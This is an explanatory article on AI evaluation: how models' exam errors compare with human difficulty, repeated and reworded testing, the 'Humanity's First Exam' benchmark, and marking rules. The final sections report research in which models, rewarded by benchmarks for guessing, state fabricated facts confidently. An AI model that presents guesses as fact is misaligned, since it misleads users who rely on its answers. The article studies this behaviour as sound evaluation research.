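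Two chemistry experts then looked for reasons. On item 17, many students considered only the change in the metal's mass, while the chatbots applied the law of conservation to everything in the experiment. Items 6 and 7 used diagrams that left out the solvent molecules, a convention that students had learned but the chatbots handled badly. These explanations are plausible but untested. The experts knew which group each item favoured before they explained why, and they did not check whether the unflagged items had the same features.

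The biggest problem is that the results pool old and new models. The newer chatbots scored well above the older ones, in two separate clusters, so the average of 76% may not describe any of them. If the three newer models always got item 6 right and the three older ones never did, the pooled score would be 50%, close to the actual 48%. The newer models may therefore have no trouble with these diagrams. The chatbots also received the whole test as one document and had to return only a list of answers, which may have lowered their scores on the longer calculations. The example shows that two similar averages can hide unrelated patterns of difficulty, but it does not reliably show what current models get wrong.

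### Four Spanish health exams

A larger and more recent comparison comes from Spain, where graduates in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy take national multiple-choice exams to compete for specialist training. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) gave the 839 valid items from the January 2026 exams to 12 model configurations: GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, each with two prompts.

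The best configuration got 94.8% right. On the 828 items with complete data, the 12 configurations averaged 93%, compared with 62.5% for the human candidates. The correlation between human and machine item difficulty was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45). It was lowest in medicine, at 0.30, and highest in psychology, at 0.49.

A correlation of 0.40 is hard to interpret on its own, because the correlation would be below 1 even if people and models found exactly the same items hard. All 12 configurations answered 668 of the 828 items correctly, so those items all tie for easiest. The researchers therefore simulated the results they would expect if people and models shared a single scale of difficulty and the models were simply more able. They took the difficulties from the human results, as in the Rasch formula, and raised the models' ability until the simulated average matched the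 real one.

The correlation averaged 0.63 across 2,000 simulations and was never as low as 0.40. Versions of the formula that also allow for guessing and for items that separate strong and weak candidates more sharply led to the same conclusion. Greater ability and many perfect scores are therefore not enough to explain the mismatch.

Most of the difference between the results and the simulation is in items that are hard for people and easy for models. On 147 items, every configuration was right but fewer than half of the candidates who answered were. The simulation predicted about 51 such items. There were no items that at least 80% of people got right and most configurations got wrong, but the simulation also produced none. Models that get 93% of items right get few wrong, so finding no items of this kind is little evidence about whether people and models share a scale of difficulty.

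The researchers also looked at which wrong answers the models chose. An item with four options has three wrong ones, and one of these is usually more popular with human candidates than the others. In 672 wrong answers, the models picked this popular option 63.7% of the time. Choosing among the wrong options at random would give 33%, while choosing them in the same proportions as people would give 64.9%. The difference between 63.7% and 64.9% is well within the margin of error. So when these models are wrong, they tend to choose much the same wrong answers as people. They may not share people's misconceptions, since a well-written wrong option may look plausible for many reasons.

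García-Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. They ran each configuration only once, so they cannot say how much the answers would change on a second attempt. The 12 configurations come from just four models and two companies. The exams share one format, language and year, and the researchers did not test whether the models had seen similar questions in training. They had only totals for the human candidates, not individual answers, so they could not formally test for differential item functioning. Their simulation rejects only one kind of shared scale, in which models have the same advantage on every item.

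The model results have a smaller flaw. In nursing and pharmacy, the models received questions about images without the images, and got 71% of them right, compared with 95% of the other questions. Those mistakes reflect how the researchers gave the test, but only 24 of the 828 questions were about images.

### Difficulty predicted and difficulty experienced

Researchers can ask a model how hard a question would be for students, or they can have the model answer the question. Accurate difficulty estimates would be useful to exam writers, but only the model's answers show which questions it gets wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested 21 models on both tasks, using 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, 793 from Cambridge English reading tests and more than 2,700 from the SAT, the American college entrance test.

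For predicted difficulty, they showed a model each question with its correct answer and asked for a difficulty rating. For experienced difficulty, they hid the answer, treated the 21 models as if they were a class of students, and used the Rasch formula to estimate how hard each question was for that class. They then compared both sets of results with the difficulty for real students:

| Exam | Predicted difficulty, average correlation | Experienced difficulty, correlation |
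|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.39 |

Li and colleagues describe experienced difficulty as an even worse match for student difficulty than predicted difficulty is, but on average the two match it almost equally well. The best individual models predicted student difficulty better than this average. GPT-4.1's ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with student difficulty, while those of GPT-5, a stronger model, had one of only 0.34.

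Despite the similar averages, a model's ratings of how hard questions are for students are a poor guide to which ones the model itself will get wrong. When a model got one question wrong and another right, it had rated the first as harder only 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues call this "metacognitive blindness", but the term goes too far, because they asked the models how hard the questions were for students, not whether the models could answer them.

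Predictions of human difficulty have since improved. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rate the difficulty of some of the same medical licensing questions and of questions from the US exam for physician assistants. Its ratings correlated with human difficulty at 0.44 and 0.49. The best system in a 2024 competition on the licensing questions reached 0.25. The paper also measured experienced difficulty, using whether each of 13 freely downloadable models answered a question correctly. No single model's results correlated with human difficulty at more than 0.27.

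The ratings still tend to underestimate difficulty. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that every language model it tested had trouble recognising hard items on a large reading and writing test, and that GPT 5.4 tended to rate items as easier than they were. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that even human experts' estimates of difficulty agree only moderately with real results. How accurately a model predicts which items people find hard therefore doesn't prove whether the model finds the same items hard.

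Models also do not easily imitate weaker students. When Li and colleagues told models to answer as students of low ability, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than a percentage point. Much more detailed instructions can work. Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 15-item test on subtracting fractions and specified which of five skills each imaginary student had mastered. The correlation between simulated and real difficulty rose from 0.24 to between 0.86 and 0.90. Such simulations are useful for trying out new exam questions, but their mistakes come from the instructions, and the same model working normally would make different ones.

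### Few errors and positive correlations

Most of these correlations are positive, however, and there are few errors to compare when a model gets nearly everything right. If a model misses only 5% of items, a few odd questions can change the correlation considerably.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter on testing AI models, explains that an item far too easy or too hard for a model provides almost no information about its ability. Under the Rasch formula, the information from an item is p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. An item that a model has a 50% chance of getting right provides 0.25 units, and one with a 98% chance provides about 0.02. Exams written for people now consist largely of very easy items for leading models, which limits what the exams can show, and newer models will make even fewer errors to study.

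But the ceiling does not explain the whole mismatch. The Spanish simulation included it and still predicted a correlation of 0.63. Limiting the analysis to the 150 Spanish items that some configurations got right and others got wrong gave a correlation of 0.28, lower than for the whole set. Some of that drop is expected, because removing the items that everyone finds easy narrows the range of difficulty.

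Researchers can also use the probability a language model gives each answer option. A model may give the correct option 99% on one question and 60% on another, yet right-or-wrong scoring treats the two answers the same. When Xiong and colleagues used these probabilities instead, the highest correlations rose from 0.27 to 0.33 on the licensing exam and 0.39 on the physician assistants' exam. Right-or-wrong scoring had therefore missed some of the agreement between models and people, though the correlation was still moderate.

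*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) applied the same idea to 18 freely downloadable models, most much weaker than today's best. On an intermediate English reading test, correlations with human results ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. They were generally lower on American school tests in reading, history and economics. They were negative on some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, meaning the models tended to put more probability on the right answer when the question was harder for children.

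Studies have also found positive correlations between what people and models find hard. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5's answers reproduced the human order of difficulty with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation varies so widely between tests that a figure from one exam is a poor guide to another. Together, the studies show that models' errors are related to what people find hard, but less closely than they would be if models were simply very good students.

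### What a moderate correlation permits

A correlation of around 0.4 predicts which of two questions is harder only modestly better than guessing. On the medical licensing questions, the best of the freely downloadable models that Xiong and colleagues used as judges produced difficulty rankings that had a correlation of 0.42 with difficulty for people. When shown two questions and asked which was harder for people, that model was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone using human difficulty to predict which of two questions a model is more likely to miss could expect about the same accuracy.

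This is enough to be useful for large numbers of questions. In the Spanish exams, the configurations got 72% right on the tenth of items that were hardest for people and 100% on the easiest tenth. That puts about two in five of all their mistakes in the hardest tenth. Someone who can check only a tenth of a model's answers would find about four times as many mistakes by checking those as by checking answers at random.

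The other three in five were on questions that people found easier, so users cannot rely on human difficulty to decide which answers are safe to leave unchecked. A model's correct answer to a hard question is also weaker evidence that it can answer easier ones than a person's would be. Under the Rasch formula, a candidate who has a good chance on a hard item has an even better chance on every easier one. A model that correctly answers a question about a rare disease is more likely to get one about a common disease right, but the increase is smaller than the formula implies, and nobody can say how much smaller without testing the model.

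A moderate correlation also does not show that models often fail at questions people find easy. Li and colleagues looked for questions that were in the easiest third for students but that most models got wrong, and found almost none (1.3% in SAT mathematics and 0.4% or less in the other three exams). By a similar standard, the Spanish exams had none. On ordinary exam questions, current evidence points much more to models succeeding where people fail than to the reverse.

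But these standards would miss a lot. A question that 95% of people get right and five of 12 configurations get wrong would not have counted in the Spanish study, although relying on a model that failed it would be worrying. Running each configuration once also cannot show that a model gets a question wrong one time in ten. And exam writers leave out most of what every candidate can do, so even the easiest exam questions are harder than much of what people do at work. Measuring how models do on such easy tasks requires tests made only of easy questions.

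Anyone can make a simple version of these comparisons with a model's answers to each exam item over several runs and the share of human candidates who got each item right, which some exam authorities publish. The list of items that the model missed and nearly all the candidates got right is the most useful thing to look at first, before the correlation. In the chemistry test, that list would have begun with item 7, which 97% of the students answered correctly and the chatbots got wrong in a third of their attempts.

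## Testing easy questions, repeated and reworded

A single sitting of the chemistry test could easily have missed the problem with item 7, because a chatbot would have answered it only once. To measure how reliably a model answers easy questions, testers have to ask each one several times and vary the wording.

### The jagged frontier

Researchers call the uneven ability of AI models the "jagged frontier". *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a boundary that includes highly technical tasks but excludes some trivial ones. In one example, models from several companies have trouble looking at a picture of coffee mugs and counting how many of those in front have no steam rising from them, although the best models can win programming contests.

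Exam scores barely reflect occasional errors on easy questions. Suppose a licensing exam has 200 items, ten of which are so easy that every qualified person gets them right, and a model gets each of those ten wrong one time in ten. On average the model loses one mark, or half a percentage point, and about a third of the time it loses none (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At work, most tasks may be that easy, and the model would get one in ten of them wrong. Real exams are even less informative because they contain few items this easy.

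### Easy questions in 2023 and since

If a model never failed below a certain level of difficulty, people could safely give it any easier task. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for such a level in 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the openly developed BLOOM. The newest models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, came out in 2023.

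The researchers tested the models on five kinds of task: adding numbers, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions and rearranging information, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. They gave every question a difficulty score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people they expected to fail it, based on a survey of human expectations. They put the questions to the models in 15 different wordings.

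The models made more mistakes on questions that people expected to be harder, but they made some at almost every level of difficulty. None of the LLaMA models reached 60% correct even on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard ones. The one exception was science, the task most like an exam, where GPT-4 answered almost all the easier questions correctly.

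The tasks were not equally fair to the models, and "easy" was relative. Even the question about the largest city near Toronto had a difficulty of 92. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), the computer scientist Andreas Kaltenbrunner points out that anagrams, sums and city distances are particularly hard for language models, and that few people use the models for them. Another commentator, Pablo Haya, objects that the models were out of date. OpenAI had just released o1-preview, which works through a problem before answering, and it did much better in manual tests on the paper's own examples.

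Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also tried o1-preview and other newer models, and still found odd failures. For example, o1-preview unscrambled a 19-letter jumble into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The researchers picked examples that were striking, so these show that such failures still happened but not how often.

AI models now make almost no errors on easy questions, at least in exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four leading models of 2025 correctly answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 98.4% of the easy questions right, 97.3% of the moderate ones and 93.2% of the difficult ones. In the Spanish health exams, the models made no mistakes on the tenth of questions that people found easiest.

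The 2024 finding therefore no longer holds for exam questions. But a score of 98.4% still means about one mistake in every 60 easy questions, and asking each question only once doesn't show whether the model always fails the same few questions or occasionally fails any question.

### Solved once or solved every time

Two measures help to separate these cases. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k tries. Pass^k, or "pass to the power k", is the share it solves in all k tries. For a task that the model solves with probability p, and if the tries are independent, the chances are:

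at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

success every time = p^k

Averaging these chances over all the tasks gives pass@k and pass^k. OpenAI allowed GPT-4 ten attempts on each Codeforces problem, so its score there was a pass@10.

Consider three imaginary models that each get 97% of answers right on a single try:

| Where the mistakes are | Single try | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item succeeds 97% of the time | 97% | over 99.9% | 88.5% |
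| 6% of items succeed half the time, the rest always | 97% | 99.6% | 94.4% |
| 3% of items always fail, the rest always succeed | 97% | 97% | 97% |

An ordinary exam would give all three about the same score. In the top row, mistakes fall randomly across questions and tries, so getting a question right on all four tries is less likely than getting it right on one (0.97⁴ = 0.885), while at least one success is almost certain. In the bottom row, mistakes fall on the same questions every time, so extra tries don't change the score. A wider gap between pass@4 and pass^4 means the mistakes vary more from one try to the next.

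Running the model again won't help with fixed mistakes, but a user who has found them can avoid that kind of task. Scattered mistakes are harder to predict, but they show up when the user asks again and compares the answers. They also add up in long jobs. If a model has an independent 97% chance of getting each step right, its chance of completing 23 steps without a mistake is just under 50% (0.97²³ ≈ 0.496).

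Testers usually collect more than k answers so that the estimate doesn't depend on which k they choose. Suppose a model answers a question six times and gets it right five times. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers, and only five of those sets leave out the wrong answer. The question's pass^4 score is therefore one third, even though the model got it right 83% of the time.

A thorough test has to reword questions as well as repeat them. Many models can run with little or no randomness, and they then give much the same answer to the same wording every time. Such a model may look perfectly consistent until someone rephrases the question.

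### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a test that does both on 24 November 2026. Humanity's First Exam has 544 simple questions covering 20 basic skills, such as counting objects, doing arithmetic and following a formatting rule. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Of the 544 questions, 316 come with a picture and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). DeepMind keeps 432 of them private so that developers can't train their models on the answers.

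The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original, or "seed", question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One seed question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. A variation might ask about another letter or show another sign.

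DeepMind collected six answers to every question from each of 18 models, which could not search the web or run code. It then calculated three main scores. Pass@1 is the share of questions answered correctly on a single try. Family pass@4, the lenient measure, gives a model credit for solving a family at least once in four tries. Family pass^4, the strict measure, requires the model to answer all four questions correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers.

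The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try and had a family pass@4 of 100%, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict measure. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5% on the strict measure, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest model scored 18.6%, although it could solve more than 98% of the families at least once.

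Astra gave wrong answers 2.2% of the time, or about once in 45 questions. It failed 7.6% of the question families, each of which required 16 correct answers. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) misreads this second figure as the rate of wrong answers when it says that the best model fails roughly one in thirteen easy questions.

Astra gave 16 correct answers in a row on more families than its single-try score would suggest. If each answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, Astra would have got full marks on only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶ = 0.70). It failed only 7.6% of them, or about ten families, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a small part of the exam. If nearly all its mistakes were in those ten families, it got roughly three in ten of its answers there wrong (2.2 ÷ 7.6 = 0.29).

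So Astra resembles the middle row of the earlier table. It is reliable on most easy questions but often fails a few kinds that it can solve. Asking the same question several times would reveal much of this problem. If a model is wrong three times in ten on a question, at least one of four answers will be wrong about three-quarters of the time (1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76), and a user who saw the answers disagree would know to check.

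Most of the mistakes involved pictures. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to errors of visual perception. According to Rojas, the two most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Only 58% of the questions had pictures, so the models made mistakes on those about twice as often as on text questions, and possibly more often. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

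The overall scores therefore probably understate how reliably a model reads contracts and overstate how reliably it reads diagrams. They are also weak evidence about any single skill, since arithmetic has only three families and cause and effect only two.

With 136 families, even the overall scores are approximate. By a simple calculation, the margin of error on Astra's 92.4% is about 4.5 percentage points either way. Small differences between models could be luck, but the 19-point gap between Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is much more than luck would explain.

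People don't get every easy question right either. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single try. The best models scored 96% to 98%, although their scores cover the variations as well as the seeds. There is no comparable human figure for the strict measure, and a fair one would be difficult to get because someone who answers the same question four times will remember the first answer.

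### Questions chosen because a model had failed them

The strongest reason for caution about these scores is how DeepMind chose the questions. It used social media posts that showed models making elementary mistakes to decide which skills to test. Its staff then wrote new questions and tried each one four times on five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They kept only questions that at least one model got wrong at least once. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd, a criterion DeepMind calls "shock value".

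The exam leaves out every easy question that all five models answered correctly four times, so its failure rates don't show how often models fail easy questions in general. Suppose DeepMind's staff had written 1,000 easy questions and the five models had answered 900 of them correctly all four times. A newer model that fails 8 of the remaining 100 has failed 8% of the exam, but if it gets the other 900 right, it has failed only 0.8% of all 1,000. Making this conversion for the real exam would require knowing how many questions were dropped, and even then the result would depend on which questions the writers thought to ask.

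The selection may also affect the ranking. Google and Anthropic each had two models on the panel and OpenAI had one, so a question hard only for Gemini models or only for Claude models was more likely to get into the exam than one hard only for GPT models. If newer models inherit some of their predecessors' weaknesses, this would favour OpenAI, whose models took the first two places. The effect may be small, but it is a reason not to choose between companies based on this exam alone.

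The exam is still informative despite this. The panel consisted of older models, and one wrong answer in 20 was enough to include a question. The leading models of November 2026 might well have answered every such question correctly every time, but they didn't. The questions they failed were ones that most of the raters got right, so people would not expect these failures.

The comparison between the exam's own measures is also valid, because the models answered the same questions in both cases. The top five could solve every family but did not do so consistently, and their single-try scores of 96% to 98% showed little of this inconsistency. The strict measure also separates the leading models far better. Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon are at most two percentage points apart on a single try but 12 points apart when they have to be right every time.

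Car crash tests show which cars protect their passengers in a crash, but not how often cars crash. Similarly, Humanity's First Exam shows which models do best on questions known to cause trouble. Its users have to find out for themselves how often such questions come up in a particular job.

### Reworded and altered exam questions

Researchers have also altered real exam questions while trying to test the same knowledge. They reason that someone who understands the medicine should still find the answer when the question looks different.

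In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and replaced only the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". In one question, for example, the new option replaced "Reassurance". After a clinician checked whether the new option was correct, 68 questions remained. Six models then answered both versions of these questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

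| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The scores of the other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, fell by between 26 and 37 points, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which model had which fall. The limits of the published confidence intervals are also all multiples of 1/74, as if they came from 74 questions rather than 68. The falls are too large for this to matter much, except perhaps for DeepSeek-R1, which got only six fewer questions right.

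Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on familiar patterns of answers and are more brittle than their scores suggest. That is plausible, but the altered questions are probably also harder. In many medical questions, the test taker has to choose the best next step. Once the best option is removed, the second best may still look sensible, and the test taker has to decide that it isn't good enough. The clinician accepted the new option as correct in only 68 of 100 questions, which suggests that this kind of change often alters more than the wording.

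No doctors took the altered test. If doctors also lost 15 points, o3-mini's 16-point fall would not show a weakness specific to that model, but a 38-point fall would still need explaining. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which Bedi and colleagues class as reasoning models, lost much less than the other four models. This is some reason to expect smaller falls from today's leading models, which also reason before they answer.

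Changing only the instructions had a smaller effect. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) told 16 models that more than one option could be correct, although MedQA questions normally have exactly one correct option. The median score fell from 86% to 80%. Four models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, stayed above 90%, but three weaker ones lost more than 35%. The new instruction is misleading, so some of these mistakes may come from models following it.

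Pan and colleagues also report that 94% of previously correct answers became wrong under further testing, in which a program kept changing its approach over several rounds until the model made a mistake. The figure shows that persistent testing can usually produce an error, but it doesn't measure how often errors occur in normal use.

Shuffling the answer options is a milder change still. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* tested five models on five versions of an exam with the options in random order. All five averaged above 80%, and OpenAI's o1-preview outscored the majority vote of a group of medical physicists. Strong models can therefore keep a high score when the position of the right answer changes. This is one of the few tests of altered questions that includes a human comparison, although a majority vote is harder to beat than a typical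 physicist.

The most prominent recent test used medical questions with images. Nature Medicine published it in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. An early version, *The illusion of readiness* (2025), covered six leading models and six sets of medical questions. Gu (2025) reports that leading models could often guess the right answer without essential information such as the image. Yet slight changes to the prompt could confuse them, and they gave convincing but faulty explanations. Topol (2026), a cardiologist who worked on the study, lists GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models and concludes, "They're not ready".

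The models in this study were already old when it appeared. Another study in the same journal, described in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and by November DeepMind was testing GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4. Without running the test again, we can't know whether current models change their answers as easily as Claude 3.5 did.

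But the finding is partly about the questions, and that part doesn't go out of date. If a model can answer a question about an X-ray without seeing the X-ray, a correct answer is poor evidence that it can read X-rays. The same was true of the image questions in the Spanish exams that models answered without the images. A doctor could no doubt guess some of these answers from the description of the patient too, but this matters less because she has spent years looking at X-rays under supervision.

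Altered questions are most useful when the changes resemble what happens at work. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, warns that they can drift away from clinical reality, for example by using data unlike the records that doctors see. Leaving out details, misspelling drug names and adding irrelevant worries are realistic changes, because patients do all three. Giving the model five options, the last of which is "None of the other answers", is less realistic, because patients don't give doctors a list of answers to choose from.

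*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* comes closer to real use. Researchers gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 patient descriptions written by clinicians, each under 16 different conditions, for a total of 960 answers. The tool did best on moderately urgent cases and worst on the least and most urgent ones. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. An average over all the cases would have hidden this, even though mistakes do the most harm in the most serious cases.

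Someone with a particular job in mind can combine these methods on a small scale by taking routine tasks from the job, writing three variations of each that a colleague or customer might plausibly send, and running every version four times. The tasks should come from ordinary work, not a collection of known failures, so that the results give some indication of how often the model will fail. A colleague should answer the variations too, because a version that confuses both the colleague and the model is badly written. The number of tasks needed depends on how rare mistakes have to be.

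If a mistake appears in some runs but not others, a user can ask again and compare the answers. If it appears in every run of one version of the question and never in the others, the wording is probably the cause. If the model fails all four versions every time, it probably can't do the task, and someone else should do it.

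## Testing for confident wrong answers

A wrong answer is less dangerous when the model says it is unsure, because the user can then check it. But most exams give zero both to a wrong drug dose stated as fact and to an honest "I don't know". A high score therefore doesn't show how often a model states a made-up fact, source or detail as if it were true, which researchers usually call hallucination.

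### How marking rules reward guessing

On a one-mark question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 marks on average and a blank earns 0. Some exams remove this advantage by deducting marks for wrong answers. Deducting 1/3 of a mark brings the average for a blind guess down to 0 (0.25 − 0.75 × 1/3 = 0). A candidate who can rule out one option still gains a little on average by guessing among the other three.

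Larger penalties also discourage educated guesses. If a test taker has a chance p of being right and the penalty is L, answering earns p − (1 − p) × L on average. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty has to be

L = t ÷ (1 − t)

This comes to 1 mark at 50% confidence, 3 marks at 75% and 9 marks at 90%.

Suppose two models take a 100-question exam. Model A gets 90 right and 10 wrong. Model B gets 88 right and 2 wrong, and abstains on the other 10.

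| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 88 |
| 1/4 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| 1 | 80 | 86 |
| 9 | 0 | 70 |

An ordinary exam ranks A first, although A may know no more than B. If B had guessed on its ten blanks and got two right, it would have matched A's score. But one in ten of A's answers is wrong, compared with one in 45 of B's, and B's user also knows which ten questions still need an answer.

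### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that both training and marking push models towards guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A model can learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but birthdays don't follow patterns. A model can learn from thousands of obituaries that a date follows "was born on", and it will then produce a plausible date for someone whose birthday never appeared in the text. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

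They prove that this happens even when the training text contains no errors. The proof compares writing true statements with an easier task, sorting an equal mix of true and false statements into the right piles. Any language model can do the sorting, because we can count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The result is roughly

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

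The exact version subtracts two terms. One is small when there are far more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, where 364 of 365 dates are wrong. The other is small when the model's probabilities match how often things occur in the training text, which pretraining encourages. A model that can't tell real birthdays from false ones will misclassify about half of them, so nearly all the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

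For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the share that appear only once in the training text gives a rough minimum for the error rate. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next one would be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear many times.

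Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth might give it fewer points than an answer with invented facts. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so models are always in what Kalai and colleagues call "test-taking" mode.

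*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

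### Other explanations for fabrication

Benchmarks are unlikely to be the whole cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to the people who rate answers during later training, who often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one. The model learns to produce what they prefer, and changing how benchmarks award marks would not alter that. OpenAI's data on GPT-4 fit either explanation. The model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers, but matched less well afterwards.

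Others argue that fabrication is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and others that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a list of stored answers and a calculator would never fabricate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Both can be right, since a model that can abstain doesn't have to match the truth on every input. But such a program would be of little use, and the practical difficulty is abstaining on the right questions.

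GPT-5-mini is some evidence against a strong version of the incentive argument. It abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions at a time when most benchmarks still rewarded guessing, so developers can evidently reduce fabrication without waiting for the benchmarks to change. The marking rules still discourage them from doing so, because the more cautious model gets a lower score.

### Telling the model the penalty

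Kalai and colleagues propose adding the marking rule to each question, which they call an open rubric. A question might end with a note that a wrong answer loses 3 marks, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine also deduct marks for wrong answers, as the SAT once did, and candidates know the rule in advance. The 2025 version of the paper mistakenly gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2 marks, which the 2026 version corrects.

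In February 2026 the researchers tested the idea on four models. They first used a simple way to reduce fabrication without stating any penalty. The model answered each SimpleQA question twice, then compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The published scores imply these results:

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
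| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

Comparing two answers removed a third of Claude's wrong answers and about two-thirds of the other models'. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it.

Stating a penalty of 1 mark improved the scores even without the second answer. GPT-5's score per 100 questions, counting that penalty, rose from 5 to 18, and Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22. Models can therefore adjust how often they guess, but not by enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 marks, all four scored below zero, which is the score a program would get by always answering "I don't know".

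With an open rubric, the double-answer method raised scores at every penalty, including zero. Kalai and colleagues take this as evidence that open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt such methods. The gain at zero is weaker evidence, because there the model used its two attempts to choose the better answer instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues also did not train a model under the new rules to check whether it fabricated less. The experiment therefore shows that the proposed marking would reward caution, but not how much developers would respond. They acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well when told the penalty may still guess in an ordinary conversation.

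### Measuring calibration

Testers can easily measure abstention by counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals to answer separately. Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, takes more work to measure. Testers ask the model to give a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer, group answers with similar confidence, and check what share of each group is right. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right.

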